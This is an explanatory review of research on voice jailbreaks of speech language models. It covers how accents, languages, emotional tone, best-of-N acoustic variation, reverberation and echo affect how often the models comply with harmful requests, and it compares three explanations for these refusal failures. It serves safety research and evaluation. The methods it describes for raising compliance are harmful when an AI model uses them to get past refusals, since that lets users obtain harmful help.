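# How language, speaking rhythm and tone of voice affect the safety of speech-based AI models

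## How speech models take in a voice and how their safety is measured

A speech language model is a language model that takes spoken input and answers in text or in a synthetic voice. Such models run voice assistants, telephone agents and the voice modes of chatbots. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway.

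Speech varies in ways that typed text does not. A person can say the same sentence in a Scottish or a Nigerian accent, slowly or quickly, calmly or in tears, and can change language halfway through. "Delivery" means the pitch, loudness, pace, pauses, emotion and voice quality of speech, and "cadence" means the timing part of delivery. Experiments have found that speech models refuse less reliably under several of these conditions, but researchers disagree about why. The cause may be the voice, the wording (which often changes along with the voice) or the number of tries an attacker gets.

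### From sound to answer

Suppose a woman with a strong Glasgow accent, out of breath and close to panic, asks a voice assistant how to open her front door without the key. The system's design determines what reaches the language model.

The older design is the cascade, which first transcribes the speech and then gives only the text to a language model. ChatGPT's first voice mode worked this way. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) describes it as a chain of three models, one to transcribe, one to write the answer and one to read it out, and says that the middle one "can't directly observe tone, multiple speakers, or background noises". The transcript keeps the woman's language if the recogniser covers it. Her accent is lost, except where it makes the recogniser write a wrong word. Her pace shows at most slightly, through any repetitions and hesitations the recogniser writes down, and her panic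 is lost unless she mentions it.

An end-to-end model avoids this bottleneck by giving its language model a representation of the sound, which an audio encoder and a projector prepare. Many encoders descend from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Whisper's largest version takes in sound in 30-second windows as a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands, according to *Whisper-AuT* (2026). Many of the safety experiments use Qwen2-Audio, an open model. *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) reports that Qwen2-Audio's encoder turns each window into 1,500 slices and then averages them in pairs, so the language model gets 750 audio tokens. Each token covers 40 milliseconds. Speaking pace therefore affects the number of tokens per word, which is about ten at 150 words a minute and about six at 250.

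How well the encoder handles a language depends on its training data. *Whisper-AuT* reports that the encoder in Qwen3-Omni, a later model in the same family, was trained on 80% Chinese and English speech recognition data, 10% speech recognition data in other languages and 10% general audio.

Speech encoders retain much of the information about a speaker's emotion and speaking style. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, whispering and laughing, and trained a simple classifier to identify the style from a model's internal activations. In the last third of the encoder's layers, the classifier's accuracy peaked at 82 to 85% for all four models, compared with 14% for guessing. This was true even of Whisper, which OpenAI trained only to transcribe. The researchers averaged the activations over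 each clip before classifying, which discards much of the timing, so the figures are better evidence about tone than about rhythm.

The projector is a small network that converts the encoder's output into the format the language model works with. In Qwen2-Audio it is a single linear layer that maps 1,280 numbers to 4,096. The projector rearranges the information about style but removes little of it. The classifier still scored about 78 to 81% on the projector's output in Qwen2-Audio and its successor, Qwen2.5-Omni. Results inside the language model vary, and Koduru and colleagues found that much of the style information the encoder had kept never showed in the answers. They did not study accent, but it can evidently affect the answers of some models, since OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says, in its example of a good answer to a question about a speaker's accent, that the person sounds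 British.

So the end-to-end model has the woman's panic available. Does that make it behave differently from a cascade? Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives a precise way to ask. Let $A$ be the audio, $T$ its transcript and $Y$ the correct answer to some task. The "acoustic surplus" of the task is

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Where the surplus is near zero, the transcript already holds everything relevant, and an end-to-end model should give the same answers as a cascade built on the same language model, mistakes included. Billa tested this by pairing each of three open models with exactly such a cascade. Ultravox came out as nearly a cascade in disguise. On sorting news stories by topic the two agreed at 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full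 agreement, and when both were wrong they picked the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio diverged more, with agreement between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks of this kind. Looking inside these two models, Billa found the words of the transcript emerging in the language model's hidden states, and performance depended on them.

None of Billa's tasks involved refusals, but the argument extends to them. If the words alone make a request harmful, the surplus on the question "should the model refuse this?" is about zero, so delivery should not change the model's decision. The locked-out woman's case is different because her panic is real evidence about why she is asking.

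Commercial systems have become harder to classify. GPT-Live, a voice system OpenAI launched in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time. It hands harder questions to a separate frontier model, according to *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026). With the earlier GPT-4o, OpenAI ran a moderation filter over a transcript of the user's speech. An outside tester who gets a refusal from such a product can't tell which component produced it.

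### The first voice jailbreaks

Attacks through sound are older than speech language models. In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner computed changes to recordings, almost unnoticeable to a human listener, that made a speech recogniser output a sentence they had chosen. They needed access to the recogniser's internals, and the attack produced only a false transcript. Voice jailbreaks of a chatbot followed in May 2024, when Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, played synthetic speech from a laptop to a phone running the ChatGPT app. The app answered their 30 forbidden questions 23% of the time when they were asked plainly. Jailbreaks written for text and then read aloud got answers only 3% of the time, because they took nearly three minutes to speak on average and a natural pause could set off a reply before the question had come. Short fictional framings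 that the researchers wrote for speech reached 78%. The paper presents this as a rise from 3% to 78%, but the 23% for plain questions is probably a fairer baseline.

Shen and colleagues raised the rate from 23% to 78% by changing the wording. When they changed the voice instead, three synthetic voices gave identical rates in all six categories of question. This is probably because they tested a cascade, in which three clear voices reading the same question produce the same transcript. They describe the app's voice mode as end-to-end, but Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, pointed out on 15 May 2024 that the app still passed speech through Whisper and sent the language model only text. *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (2024), which found spoken jailbreaks slightly less successful than typed ones, also used the app, in June of that year, and so may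 have tested a cascade too.

### Whether refusals carry over

Developers do most of their safety training on text and, as far as outsiders can tell, in English, though they seldom publish the mix of languages. A speech model therefore has to apply what it learned mostly from text to spoken requests. A refusal carries over when a model that refuses a typed request also refuses the same words spoken aloud.

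OpenAI reported that GPT-4o did well by that standard. It converted existing text safety tests into synthetic speech and compared the model's responses to the two versions. The model gave unsafe responses 5% of the time with text and 7% with audio. It wrongly refused 19% of harmless requests in text and 18% in audio. In a separate test with 27 English voices from many countries, OpenAI found no variation in safety behaviour between voices.

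These are good results for clearly read English. The system card lists intonation, emotional tone, background noise and cross-talk as things that synthetic test speech may not capture, and it mentions anecdotal evidence that poor audio quality, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safeguards. Two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes transfer more cautiously. It says that strong scores on synthetic spoken prompts indicate that safety training transfers to clear, deliberately constructed risks, but that these scores may not translate to behaviour with real users, who are often ambiguous and sometimes persistent.

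### Counting failures

Many of the experiments on voice jailbreaks assume a black-box attacker: someone who can send audio and read the reply, with no view of the model's internals. Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, write the model as a function $\mathcal{M}$ from audio to text and the attacker's problem as a search for

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \Pr[\mathcal{M}(a) \in \mathcal{R}],$$

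the recording $a$ most likely to draw a response from the set $\mathcal{R}$ of harmful ones. Their attacker makes recordings with a speech synthesiser, $a = g(x, s)$, where $x$ is the text and $s$ the style of speaking. This notation is handy for reading the whole literature. An experiment that holds $x$ fixed and changes only $s$ (a matched-text test) measures delivery. An experiment that changes both can't separate them, however striking its result.

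The standard measure is the attack success rate. In the notation of Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, an attack turns each of $n$ harmful requests $x_i$ into a modified version $\tilde{x}_i$, and an evaluator $E_\pi$ gives the response a 1 if it is unsafe under a policy $\pi$ and a 0 otherwise:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_\pi\big(\tilde{x}_i, \mathcal{M}(\tilde{x}_i)\big).$$

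A model that refused everything would score a perfect zero and be useless, so Feng and colleagues add the benign refusal rate. For $m$ harmless requests $x_j^b$ with responses $\hat{o}_j^b$, and an indicator $R_\pi$ that is 1 when the system refuses,

$$\text{benign refusal rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R_\pi\big(x_j^b, \hat{o}_j^b\big).$$

The results depend heavily on which evaluator serves as $E_\pi$. The crudest is keyword matching, which searches the response for stock refusal phrases and counts an attack as successful if it finds none. A judge model reads the whole response and applies written criteria. Human raters do the same, but more slowly and usually on far fewer responses.

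A hypothetical example shows how much the results of these methods can differ, even when each is applied correctly. Suppose that, out of 100 responses to harmful requests, 60 are plain refusals and 15 are deflections, which neither refuse nor address the request, for instance because the model misheard and chatted about something else. Another 10 apologize and then supply the harmful content anyway, and the last 15 simply comply. Keyword matching counts the deflections as successful attacks and misses the apologetic answers, which gives a success rate of 30%. A good judge model counts the 25 responses with harmful content, which gives 25%. A human expert who finds 7 of those too vague to be useful reports 18%.

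Published rates differ in this way. Two members of Shen and colleagues' team labelled every response by hand according to whether it answered the forbidden question. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether a response contained harmful information and broke OpenAI's policy, and one of the three models it judged was the realtime version of GPT-4o. Feng and colleagues also used a language model, but to judge whether the response materially increased harm. A gap of a few points between two papers may therefore not reflect a difference in safety. Deflections need particular scrutiny in speech research, because a careful judge will score them as safe, which makes a model look well defended when it simply can't make out a hurried or heavily accented request.

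### One attempt or many

An attacker whose recording fails can make another one. Best-of-N testing builds this in: it tries $N$ versions of each request and counts the request as a success if any version works. If each version succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $N$ fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p$ at 5%, this comes to $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%, for six versions, and more than 99% for a hundred. The figure rises even though the model is no weaker. This matters when comparing results such as those of Feng and colleagues, who report 46% for a best-of-N attack that varied the voice and 7% for plain spoken requests.

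Real attempts are not independent, however. Some requests fail every time, whatever the voice, while others are borderline and often succeed. If the average success rate is again 5%, but half the requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do, six tries succeed for 23% of requests, and no number of tries can raise that above 50%. In the extreme case, where one request in twenty always succeeds and the rest never do, six tries give the same 5% as one. The formula therefore overstates how often blind repetition succeeds when requests differ in difficulty. It can also understate the danger, because an attacker who learns from each refusal may raise $p$ with later attempts.

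For these reasons, one can't infer the effect of any single accent or emotion from a best-of-N rate. A cleaner comparison gives the plain recording the same number of tries as the varied ones, because a model that samples its answers at random may refuse a recording on one try and comply with it on the next.

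## Three explanations of why spoken requests get past refusals

Researchers have offered three explanations of why speech models fail to refuse, all of which borrow from a theory about text models. The delivery explanation is that tone, pace and emotion reach the model through a channel that text-based safety training never covered. The meaning explanation is that an attack works through what the speaker says, such as a translation, a fictional framing or a persuasive story, and that tone adds little. The variation explanation is that almost any unfamiliar change to a recording weakens refusal slightly, so an attacker who tries enough changes eventually finds one that works.

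### Why a model can follow a request it never learned to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a huge and varied body of text, and later train it to refuse on a much smaller set of examples. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, argued that the model's abilities therefore generalise further than its refusals do. They called this mismatched generalisation. In set notation, let $C$ be the inputs a model can follow and $S$ the inputs on which its safety training works. Harmful requests get through when they fall in

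$$C \setminus S,$$

the inputs that the model understands but has not learned to refuse.

Their main example was Base64, a standard code that computers use to write data as letters and digits. GPT-4 complied with 3% of 32 harmful requests in plain English and with 34% of the same requests in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% of the Base64 requests because it usually couldn't read them, and 91% of its responses were neither a refusal nor a relevant answer. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it was better at reading the code. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. If the same holds for sound, a speech model that gets better at hearing emotion could become easier to jailbreak with emotional speech, unless its safety training improves too.

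Wei and colleagues described a second way safety training can fail, which they called competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing would break a harmless-looking instruction. In one test, instructions that ruled out the usual refusal phrases got GPT-4 to comply with 25% of the harmful requests. When the researchers gave it the opposite instructions, it complied with none.

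*From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applied both ideas to models that take more than text, but they remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues tested closed models whose training data they could not inspect, and two years later *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. Mismatched generalisation also becomes circular if the only evidence that an input lay outside the safety training is that the model failed to refuse it. The theory could then explain any jailbreak after the fact, but it could not predict which inputs would work. Testing it requires an independent measure of how unfamiliar the input was, and a check that the model can answer harmless questions in the same form.

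### Delivery as a channel of its own

People signal emotion and intent by changing pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality together. An end-to-end model receives much of this information, but the text examples that taught it to refuse contain none. Its training therefore gives little assurance that a request it refuses in text will also be refused when spoken in a frightened voice. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) argues this from experiments that kept the words fixed and varied the delivery. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept the words fixed and varied the speaker's emotion, and concluded that the safety a model learns from text is partly lost when the model is adapted to speech.

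Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, add an argument about the weakest link. An attacker who can choose between typing and speaking will choose whichever works better. If the two routes succeed with probabilities $p_{\text{text}}$ and $p_{\text{speech}}$, the attacker can get

$$\max(p_{\text{text}},\, p_{\text{speech}}),$$

and adding speech to a text model can raise this figure but never lower it. The argument holds whatever the reason for the weakness in speech.

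Proponents of this explanation are less sure what a frightened voice does once the model has registered it. Qian and Li consider two main possibilities. Emotionally intense speech may seldom occur in safety training, so the model handles it as poorly as GPT-4 handled Base64. Or the model may treat distress as a sign of a crisis and put helping ahead of refusing, which would be a case of competing objectives. They measured how far Qwen2-Audio's activations pointed along a "refusal direction", a pattern associated with refusing. The value fell from +0.42 for neutral speech to −0.31 for panicked speech. Either mechanism could produce this fall, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. They also acknowledge that each of their speaking styles changes several acoustic features at once, and that small differences in how well the model recognised the words may remain.

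The results of the emotion study by Feng and colleagues do not fit either mechanism well. No single emotion was the riskiest for every model, whereas a crisis response should make fear or sadness the riskiest. For five of the ten models, the riskiest emotion was most dangerous at medium intensity. If rarity in training data were the cause, extreme emotion should be more dangerous, since it is presumably rarer. Feng and colleagues leave the cause open.

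Roh and colleagues suspect that the cause is a lack of safety training on audio, but they also suggest that slight transcription errors help harmful requests get past refusals. In that case the model fails because it gets the words wrong, and a cascade would have the same problem. English was an exception in their tests, with speech no riskier than text. A lack of safety training on audio should affect English too, unless the model represents English speech and text so similarly that refusals carry over.

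### Meaning does the work

A request is normally harmful because of its words, so a model that decides well should ignore the tone, and an attacker has to change the words. An attacker can translate a request into a language with fewer refusal examples, and Wei and colleagues list translation among the disguises that safety training may not cover. Fiction and persuasion create a conflict between the model's helpfulness and its caution. All of these methods also work on typed requests, so explaining them doesn't require a separate theory of voice.

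Yu and colleagues provide direct evidence for this explanation, although they argue that delivery is a separate channel. Their main attacks combined expressive speech with jailbreak scripts such as fictional stories. In a control experiment, they asked for the harmful content directly, without a script. GPT-4o complied with 5% of the requests as text, 6% in a plain synthetic voice and 6% in an authoritative one. They concluded that tone alone was not enough. However, they tested only one expressive style in the control and reported figures for only one model, so the result may not hold for a panicked voice or a model with weaker safety training.

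Research on text dominance gives a reason to expect this result. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) found that speech models tended to label clearly emotional speech as neutral when the words were neutral. In *DEAF* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on conflicts between sound and text, the audio version of GPT-4o identified the speaker's emotion 93.6% of the time when the prompt stated the right one, and at most 2.9% of the time when text and voice conflicted. *DEAF* concludes that models register acoustic differences but follow the text instead. This could be specific to the Whisper encoders that many speech models share. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tested that possibility on four models that use Whisper-type encoders and two that don't.

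In these tests, a model names an emotion or describes a speaker, which is a different task from deciding whether to refuse. A model could fail to report the panic in a voice and still refuse less often because of it. Text dominance therefore makes the meaning explanation more plausible but does not confirm it.

### Any unfamiliar change, tried often enough

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly varied the speed, pitch, volume and background sound of spoken requests until a model complied. They argue that the particular changes hardly matter, and that the attack works because each change gives the model a slightly different input and the model samples its answers at random.

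Their evidence is that they found no consistent pattern in which changes worked. A special weakness to fast speech, for example, should have produced one. A single change, such as a new accent or an emotional voice, raised the success rate by at most about five percentage points. None of 480 random combinations of changes worked on more than 4% of the requests. When the researchers replayed recordings that had already succeeded, the model gave a harmful answer only 15% of the time on average. They also found no link between the kind of change and the topic of the request.

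Chance in the model's answers is not enough, however. Varied recordings did better than the same number of repeats of an unaltered one, and a little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a model always refuses the plain recording of a request. One altered version in fifty succeeds 15% of the time, and the other versions never do. A fresh alteration then has a 0.3% chance of success ($0.02 \times 0.15$), and the chance that at least one of 500 fresh alterations succeeds is

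$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{500} \approx 78\%.$$

Repeating the plain recording five hundred times would achieve nothing. In terms of mismatched generalisation, refusal fails on many small groups of inputs scattered among those where it works, and random variation is a way of finding them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) similarly proposes that, with text, a model may resist several techniques used one at a time but fail when they are combined, because the combination is further from its safety training.

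A random mixture of pitch, speed and noise seldom sounds like a human emotion, so the lack of pattern doesn't rule out a weakness to coherent emotional speech. The single-voice tests are more direct evidence, but they covered only a few models from 2024. Qian and Li report much larger single-attempt effects on Qwen2-Audio.

### What each explanation predicts

Four kinds of test can help to separate the explanations.

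| Test | Delivery | Meaning | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, different tone | Some tones clearly weaken refusal on the first attempt | Little change | Small changes, with no tone reliably the worst |
| Same language, speech against text | Speech is riskier, especially when expressive | No difference if the model makes out the words | Speech is slightly riskier, because it is less familiar |
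| Meaningless acoustic changes | Little effect if the model responds to emotion, a clear one if it responds to rarity | No effect unless the words become unclear | About as much effect as a change of tone |
| One attempt against many | Much of the effect appears on the first attempt | Extra attempts help mainly when the wording changes | A weak effect at first, growing as varied recordings accumulate |

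Meaningless changes, such as an echo that leaves the words intelligible, are the most useful test of the delivery explanation because they separate its two mechanisms, emotion and unfamiliar sound. An echo carries no distress, so if it weakens refusal as much as a panicked voice does, the model is probably reacting to unfamiliar sound. The delivery explanation is then hard to distinguish from the variation explanation. If a panicked voice weakens refusal much more than an echo that is equally hard to transcribe, the emotion itself probably matters.

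Comparing speech with text requires using the same model for both. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) gave identical transcripts to a text-only model and an audio-capable one, and asked both to judge the emotion. They were about equally accurate overall, but on one of three collections of clips, the audio-capable model made fewer errors where the emotional cues conflicted, a pattern the text-only model did not show. Neither model received audio, so a gap between a text model and a speech model may come from how each reads words.

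Feng and colleagues found that every model has a different worst emotion. Each model may have its own gap in training, or the ranking may be partly chance. Repeating the test with new requests would help distinguish the two, because a real gap should produce the same worst emotion again.

### Where the explanations are compatible

A simple model shows how all three could be partly right. Let the chance that a model complies be

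$$\Pr(\text{comply}) = \sigma(m + d + v), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $m$ stands for the meaning of the words, $d$ for the delivery and $v$ for accidental features of the recording, which change with every new version. The function $\sigma$ turns any total into a probability between 0 and 1.

If an urgent voice adds 0.5 to the total, a blunt request that would succeed 5% of the time succeeds 8% of the time, while a cleverly framed request that would succeed 50% of the time succeeds 62% of the time. A control experiment with blunt requests, like that of Yu and colleagues, could therefore find almost no effect even if delivery matters a good deal once a script has brought the model close to complying. Each repeated attempt draws a new value of $v$, so a borderline request will eventually get one that lets it succeed.

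Consistent with this explanation, Hughes and colleagues found that requests that were hard to jailbreak in one Gemini model tended to be hard in another, with correlations above 0.5 for each of the six voices they compared. This suggests that a request's content largely determines how close it is to succeeding, even when random variation decides which recording gets through.

The remaining disagreement is about the size of $d$ and whether it varies between requests. The answer may well differ between models. Delivery can have only a small effect in Ultravox, which was close to a cascade in Billa's tests, but a larger one in Qwen2-Audio, the main subject of Qian and Li's experiments.

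## Other languages and accents: is speech riskier than text?

Researchers documented a language gap in typed requests before anyone measured one in speech. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into low-resource languages (languages with little text for a model to learn from) and gave them to GPT-4. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that translation raised the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%, and that the rates were much lower for languages with more training text. The 79% is a best-of-N figure, which counts a request as successful if any of its translations got through. At about the same time, Deng and colleagues found that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user was not attempting an attack.

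Text models have improved since then, but unevenly. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, on the same 75 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe responses in English and five to eight in each of the other languages, or 9.3% across those five. With so few requests, the true English rate could be as high as about 5%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Some models do far better than others. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), one model refused 86% of harmful requests in Swahili, while two others refused 39% and 23%. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that eight of ten models gave fewer safe responses in South-East Asian languages than in English, and *IndicSafe* (2026) found that safety also transferred unreliably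 to twelve Indic languages.

A model can understand a harmful request in Swahili and still fail to refuse it. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested whether the internal pattern associated with refusal in English also appeared when models read harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most cases, less than 10% of the pattern was present. The models seemed to represent the meaning of the requests without connecting it to refusal, as mismatched generalisation predicts. A high refusal rate can also mislead. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found that refusal rates in Hausa did not show whether a model was well trained or too weak in the language to comply.

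### The same requests spoken aloud

Roh and colleagues studied the same question in speech. They took 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard English collection, machine-translated them into five European languages and generated recordings with a commercial speech synthesiser. They gave the typed and spoken versions to five open models: Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, MERaLiON, MiniCPM and Ultravox. They chose these models because, according to a public leaderboard, each refused at least 94% of harmful spoken requests. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, judged the responses. The attack success rates, averaged over the five models, were as follows.

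| Language | Typed | Spoken | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.38% | 2.02% | −0.36 |
| French | 3.53% | 4.79% | +1.26 |
| Spanish | 3.15% | 5.44% | +2.29 |
| German | 3.92% | 12.31% | +8.39 |
| Italian | 4.07% | 6.54% | +2.47 |
| Portuguese | 6.13% | 6.29% | +0.16 |
| Average | 3.86% | 6.23% | +2.37 |

On average, speech attacks succeed 1.6 times as often as text attacks. The ratio of 3.1 in the paper's abstract is for German alone, which accounts for 59% of the combined gap between speech and text. Without German, the average success rates are 5.0% for speech and 3.9% for text. In English, text attacks succeed slightly more often than speech attacks, by about two requests in 520.

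The German result is hard to explain. Typed German requests succeeded at an ordinary rate, so the cause doesn't seem to be the translation or the models' general handling of German. Poor comprehension of spoken German doesn't explain it either. On a separate set of harmless spoken questions, the models answered 90% correctly in English, 63% in German and 58% in French, yet the French gap was only 1.3 points. Something about the synthetic German voices may be responsible, but only repeating the test with different voices could show whether it is.

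The gap between text and speech also differed by model. MERaLiON's average rose from 4.5% with text to 10.1% with speech, while MiniCPM's fell slightly, from 7.2% to 6.8%. Ultravox's rose from 2.1% to 3.1%, and most of that rise came from German. Ultravox should have a small gap if it is close to being a cascade, as Billa found.

Rates this low are sensitive to errors by the judge. When Roh and colleagues checked Llama Guard's verdicts by hand on 50 responses per language, they found that it had wrongly flagged 1.6% as unsafe on average, and 4% in German. Errors of that size matter when speech and text differ by only 2.4 points, though they would hardly matter for an attack that succeeds 40% of the time.

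### Recorded voices and newer models

*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi et al., 2026) used human voices instead of synthetic ones. Researchers at seven European institutions recorded harmful requests in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German, and 26 of them agreed to release their recordings. The team tested eight models, including Qwen2-Audio and three commercial systems, and used GPT-5.5 to judge the responses. About a third of the requests concerned stereotypes rather than crime, weapons or self-harm, so "unsafe" here also covers agreeing with a prejudiced claim.

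In English, 5.1% of responses were unsafe, compared with 10.0% in the other languages. Most of that gap came from open models. The worst, Voxtral, went from 14% in English to 28% in Spanish and French. German averaged 9%, slightly below Spanish and French, which adds to the suspicion that the voices caused the German spike in the synthetic recordings. But these figures pool several kinds of input. In about three-quarters of the trials, the harmful words were typed and the audio contained only silence or noise, so the figures are better evidence about language than about speech.

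When Savoldi and colleagues looked at each type of input separately, spoken requests had the worst results, with unsafe and borderline responses together making up 10% to 44% depending on the model. But the spoken and text versions also differed in wording. Participants spoke a harmful statement and typed a short follow-up question, whereas the text version put everything into one typed request. A model might refuse less because the request arrived in two parts.

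The comparison between text alone and text with a silent or noisy clip is cleaner, because the request is identical. For nearly all the open models, adding the clip raised the share of unsafe and borderline responses, by up to 20 percentage points for Voxtral. Silence has no accent, emotion or rhythm, so vocal delivery can't explain the rise. Perhaps any audio makes the input less like the text-only conversations in which the model learned to refuse, which would also explain part of the added risk from speech.

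A skilled attacker may still have more success with text than with speech. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) tested five models that accept both text and audio. Plain harmful requests seldom succeeded in either form, and jailbreaks written as text had the highest average success rate.

### Accents

Roh and colleagues produced accented English in two ways. For Australian, Singaporean, South African, Philippine, Kenyan and Nigerian accents, they used synthetic voices trained on accented English. They call these accents "natural", although no human recorded the requests. For the other seven accents, they gave English text to synthetic voices built for Chinese, Korean, Japanese, Arabic, Tamil, European Spanish and European Portuguese. They used 400 of the harmful requests for each accent.

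The six voices trained on accented English averaged a 2.54% success rate, ranging from 2.1% for the Nigerian voice to 3.2% for the Singaporean one. The ordinary American voice had 2.0% on the full set of 520, so these accents made almost no difference. The foreign-language voices averaged 11.42% but varied widely. The Chinese voice had 2.8%, the Tamil one 6.0%, and the others between 13% and 19%, with Japanese the highest.

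The high rates might reflect a real weakness to foreign accents. They might also come from odd sounds that a synthesiser makes in a language it wasn't built for, or from words that the model could no longer make out. Word error rates could help distinguish these explanations. They are calculated by dividing the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript by the number of words spoken. Roh and colleagues report them only for recordings they had altered with echo and similar effects, and not for any of the foreign-language voices reading English, so their data can't settle which of the three explanations is right.

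Attacks on Ultravox succeeded 1.1% of the time with the American voice and 12.0% with the foreign-language voices, close to Qwen2-Audio's 11.7%. If Ultravox works nearly as a cascade, an accent affects it mainly by changing the words it recovers. The similar rates therefore suggest that much of the effect came from garbled words. A synthesiser built for Japanese or Arabic may well mispronounce written English in ways that a Japanese or Arab speaker of English would not. This is an inference from one model's design, and transcripts of the unaltered recordings would test it far better.

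Tests with human speakers show little sign of a strong accent effect. Savoldi and colleagues compared five native speakers of English with thirteen non-native speakers. In five of the eight models, the difference between the groups was negligible or not statistically significant. Gemma 4 and Voxtral showed small effects, and OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 showed a medium-sized one. The effect in GPT-realtime-2 came from harmless but irrelevant answers, which suggests that the model had trouble understanding the speakers. The scale used in the study ranks such answers as worse than a proper refusal, so a worse score does not necessarily mean that the model complied more often.

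This comparison also has limits. The participants were speech and AI researchers, who presumably had good English. Each recorded a different set of about 30 to 40 requests, so the native and non-native groups differed in what they asked as well as how they sounded. Still, the result agrees with OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o's safety behaviour did not vary across 27 English voices, and with the small single-accent effects that Hughes and colleagues reported.

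Not every study agrees. Feng and colleagues' survey of audio jailbreaks cites work that found one family of speech models, SALMONN, markedly weaker under certain accents. Their own best-of-N attack varied language and accent along with emotion, age, gender and speaking rate, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### Reverberation, echo and a whisper filter

Roh and colleagues found the largest effects when they altered the sound of the recordings. They tested three kinds of simulated reverberation, an echo, and a filter that imitates whispering. The most effective reverberation raised the average attack success rate across the six languages from 6.23% to 33.64%. In English the rate rose from 2.02% to 17.62%, and in German from 12.31% to 41.58%.

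Reverberation and echo change how speech sounds without changing what it means, so they can help separate the explanations. But first we need to know whether the words were still recognizable. The table gives Whisper's word error rates and the rise in success relative to unaltered speech. It lists the three kinds of reverberation in order of how badly they disrupted the words on average.

| Effect | Word error rate, all languages | Rise in success, all languages (points) | Word error rate, English | Rise in success, English (points) |
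|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper filter | 10% | 11.7 | 9% | 0.1 |
| Echo | 11% | 11.7 | 9% | 0.5 |
| Reverberation, least disruptive | 26% | 27.4 | 16% | 15.6 |
| Reverberation, more disruptive | 65% | 23.3 | 38% | 23.6 |
| Reverberation, most disruptive | 71% | 22.2 | 48% | 26.4 |

In English, attacks succeed more often as the word error rate rises. The whisper filter and the echo left most words intact and hardly changed the models' behaviour, while the more a reverberation disrupted the words, the more the success rate rose. These figures alone would suggest that sound matters only when it damages the words, as the meaning explanation predicts.

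The other languages don't fit this so well. The reverberation that damaged the words least raised success the most on average. With echo, Whisper transcribed the Spanish recordings more accurately than the English ones, with error rates of 5% and 9%, yet success rose by 13 points in Spanish and by half a point in English. Spanish's higher starting point doesn't explain the difference. In the simple model where every influence adds to a total, an echo that raised Spanish from 5.4% to 18.3% should raise English from 2.0% to about 7%, but English reached only 2.5%.

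The results for accented English were more like those for Spanish. With the Australian voice, the echo left the word error rate at 10% but raised success by 7.5 points. An unfamiliar sound may do more harm when the language or accent is already less familiar to the model. Alternatively, the models may have misunderstood speech that Whisper transcribed correctly. This can happen even when a model uses a Whisper encoder, and without any echo these models answered only 66% of harmless Spanish questions correctly.

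The published figures also show signs of errors. For Spanish, four of the five models have the same success rate, to two decimal places, with the whisper filter as with one kind of reverberation. Several German and Italian entries for the whisper filter also match reverberation entries, and there are a few repeats within the echo and reverberation results. Some may be coincidences, but four matches in one row look like a copying mistake, so the non-English whisper results are unreliable. The general effect of reverberation is better supported because it also appears in separate results for accented English, but small differences between languages or models deserve little weight.

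### Compliance or garbled output?

The paper's most prominent number is a rise of 57 points, to 61%, when MERaLiON was given a Kenyan-accented voice with simulated room reverberation. For that voice and effect, Whisper's word error rate was 101%. Its transcripts had more errors than the recordings had words, which is possible because invented words count as errors. It is unclear whether MERaLiON recognised the harmful requests and complied, or produced something else that the judge flagged.

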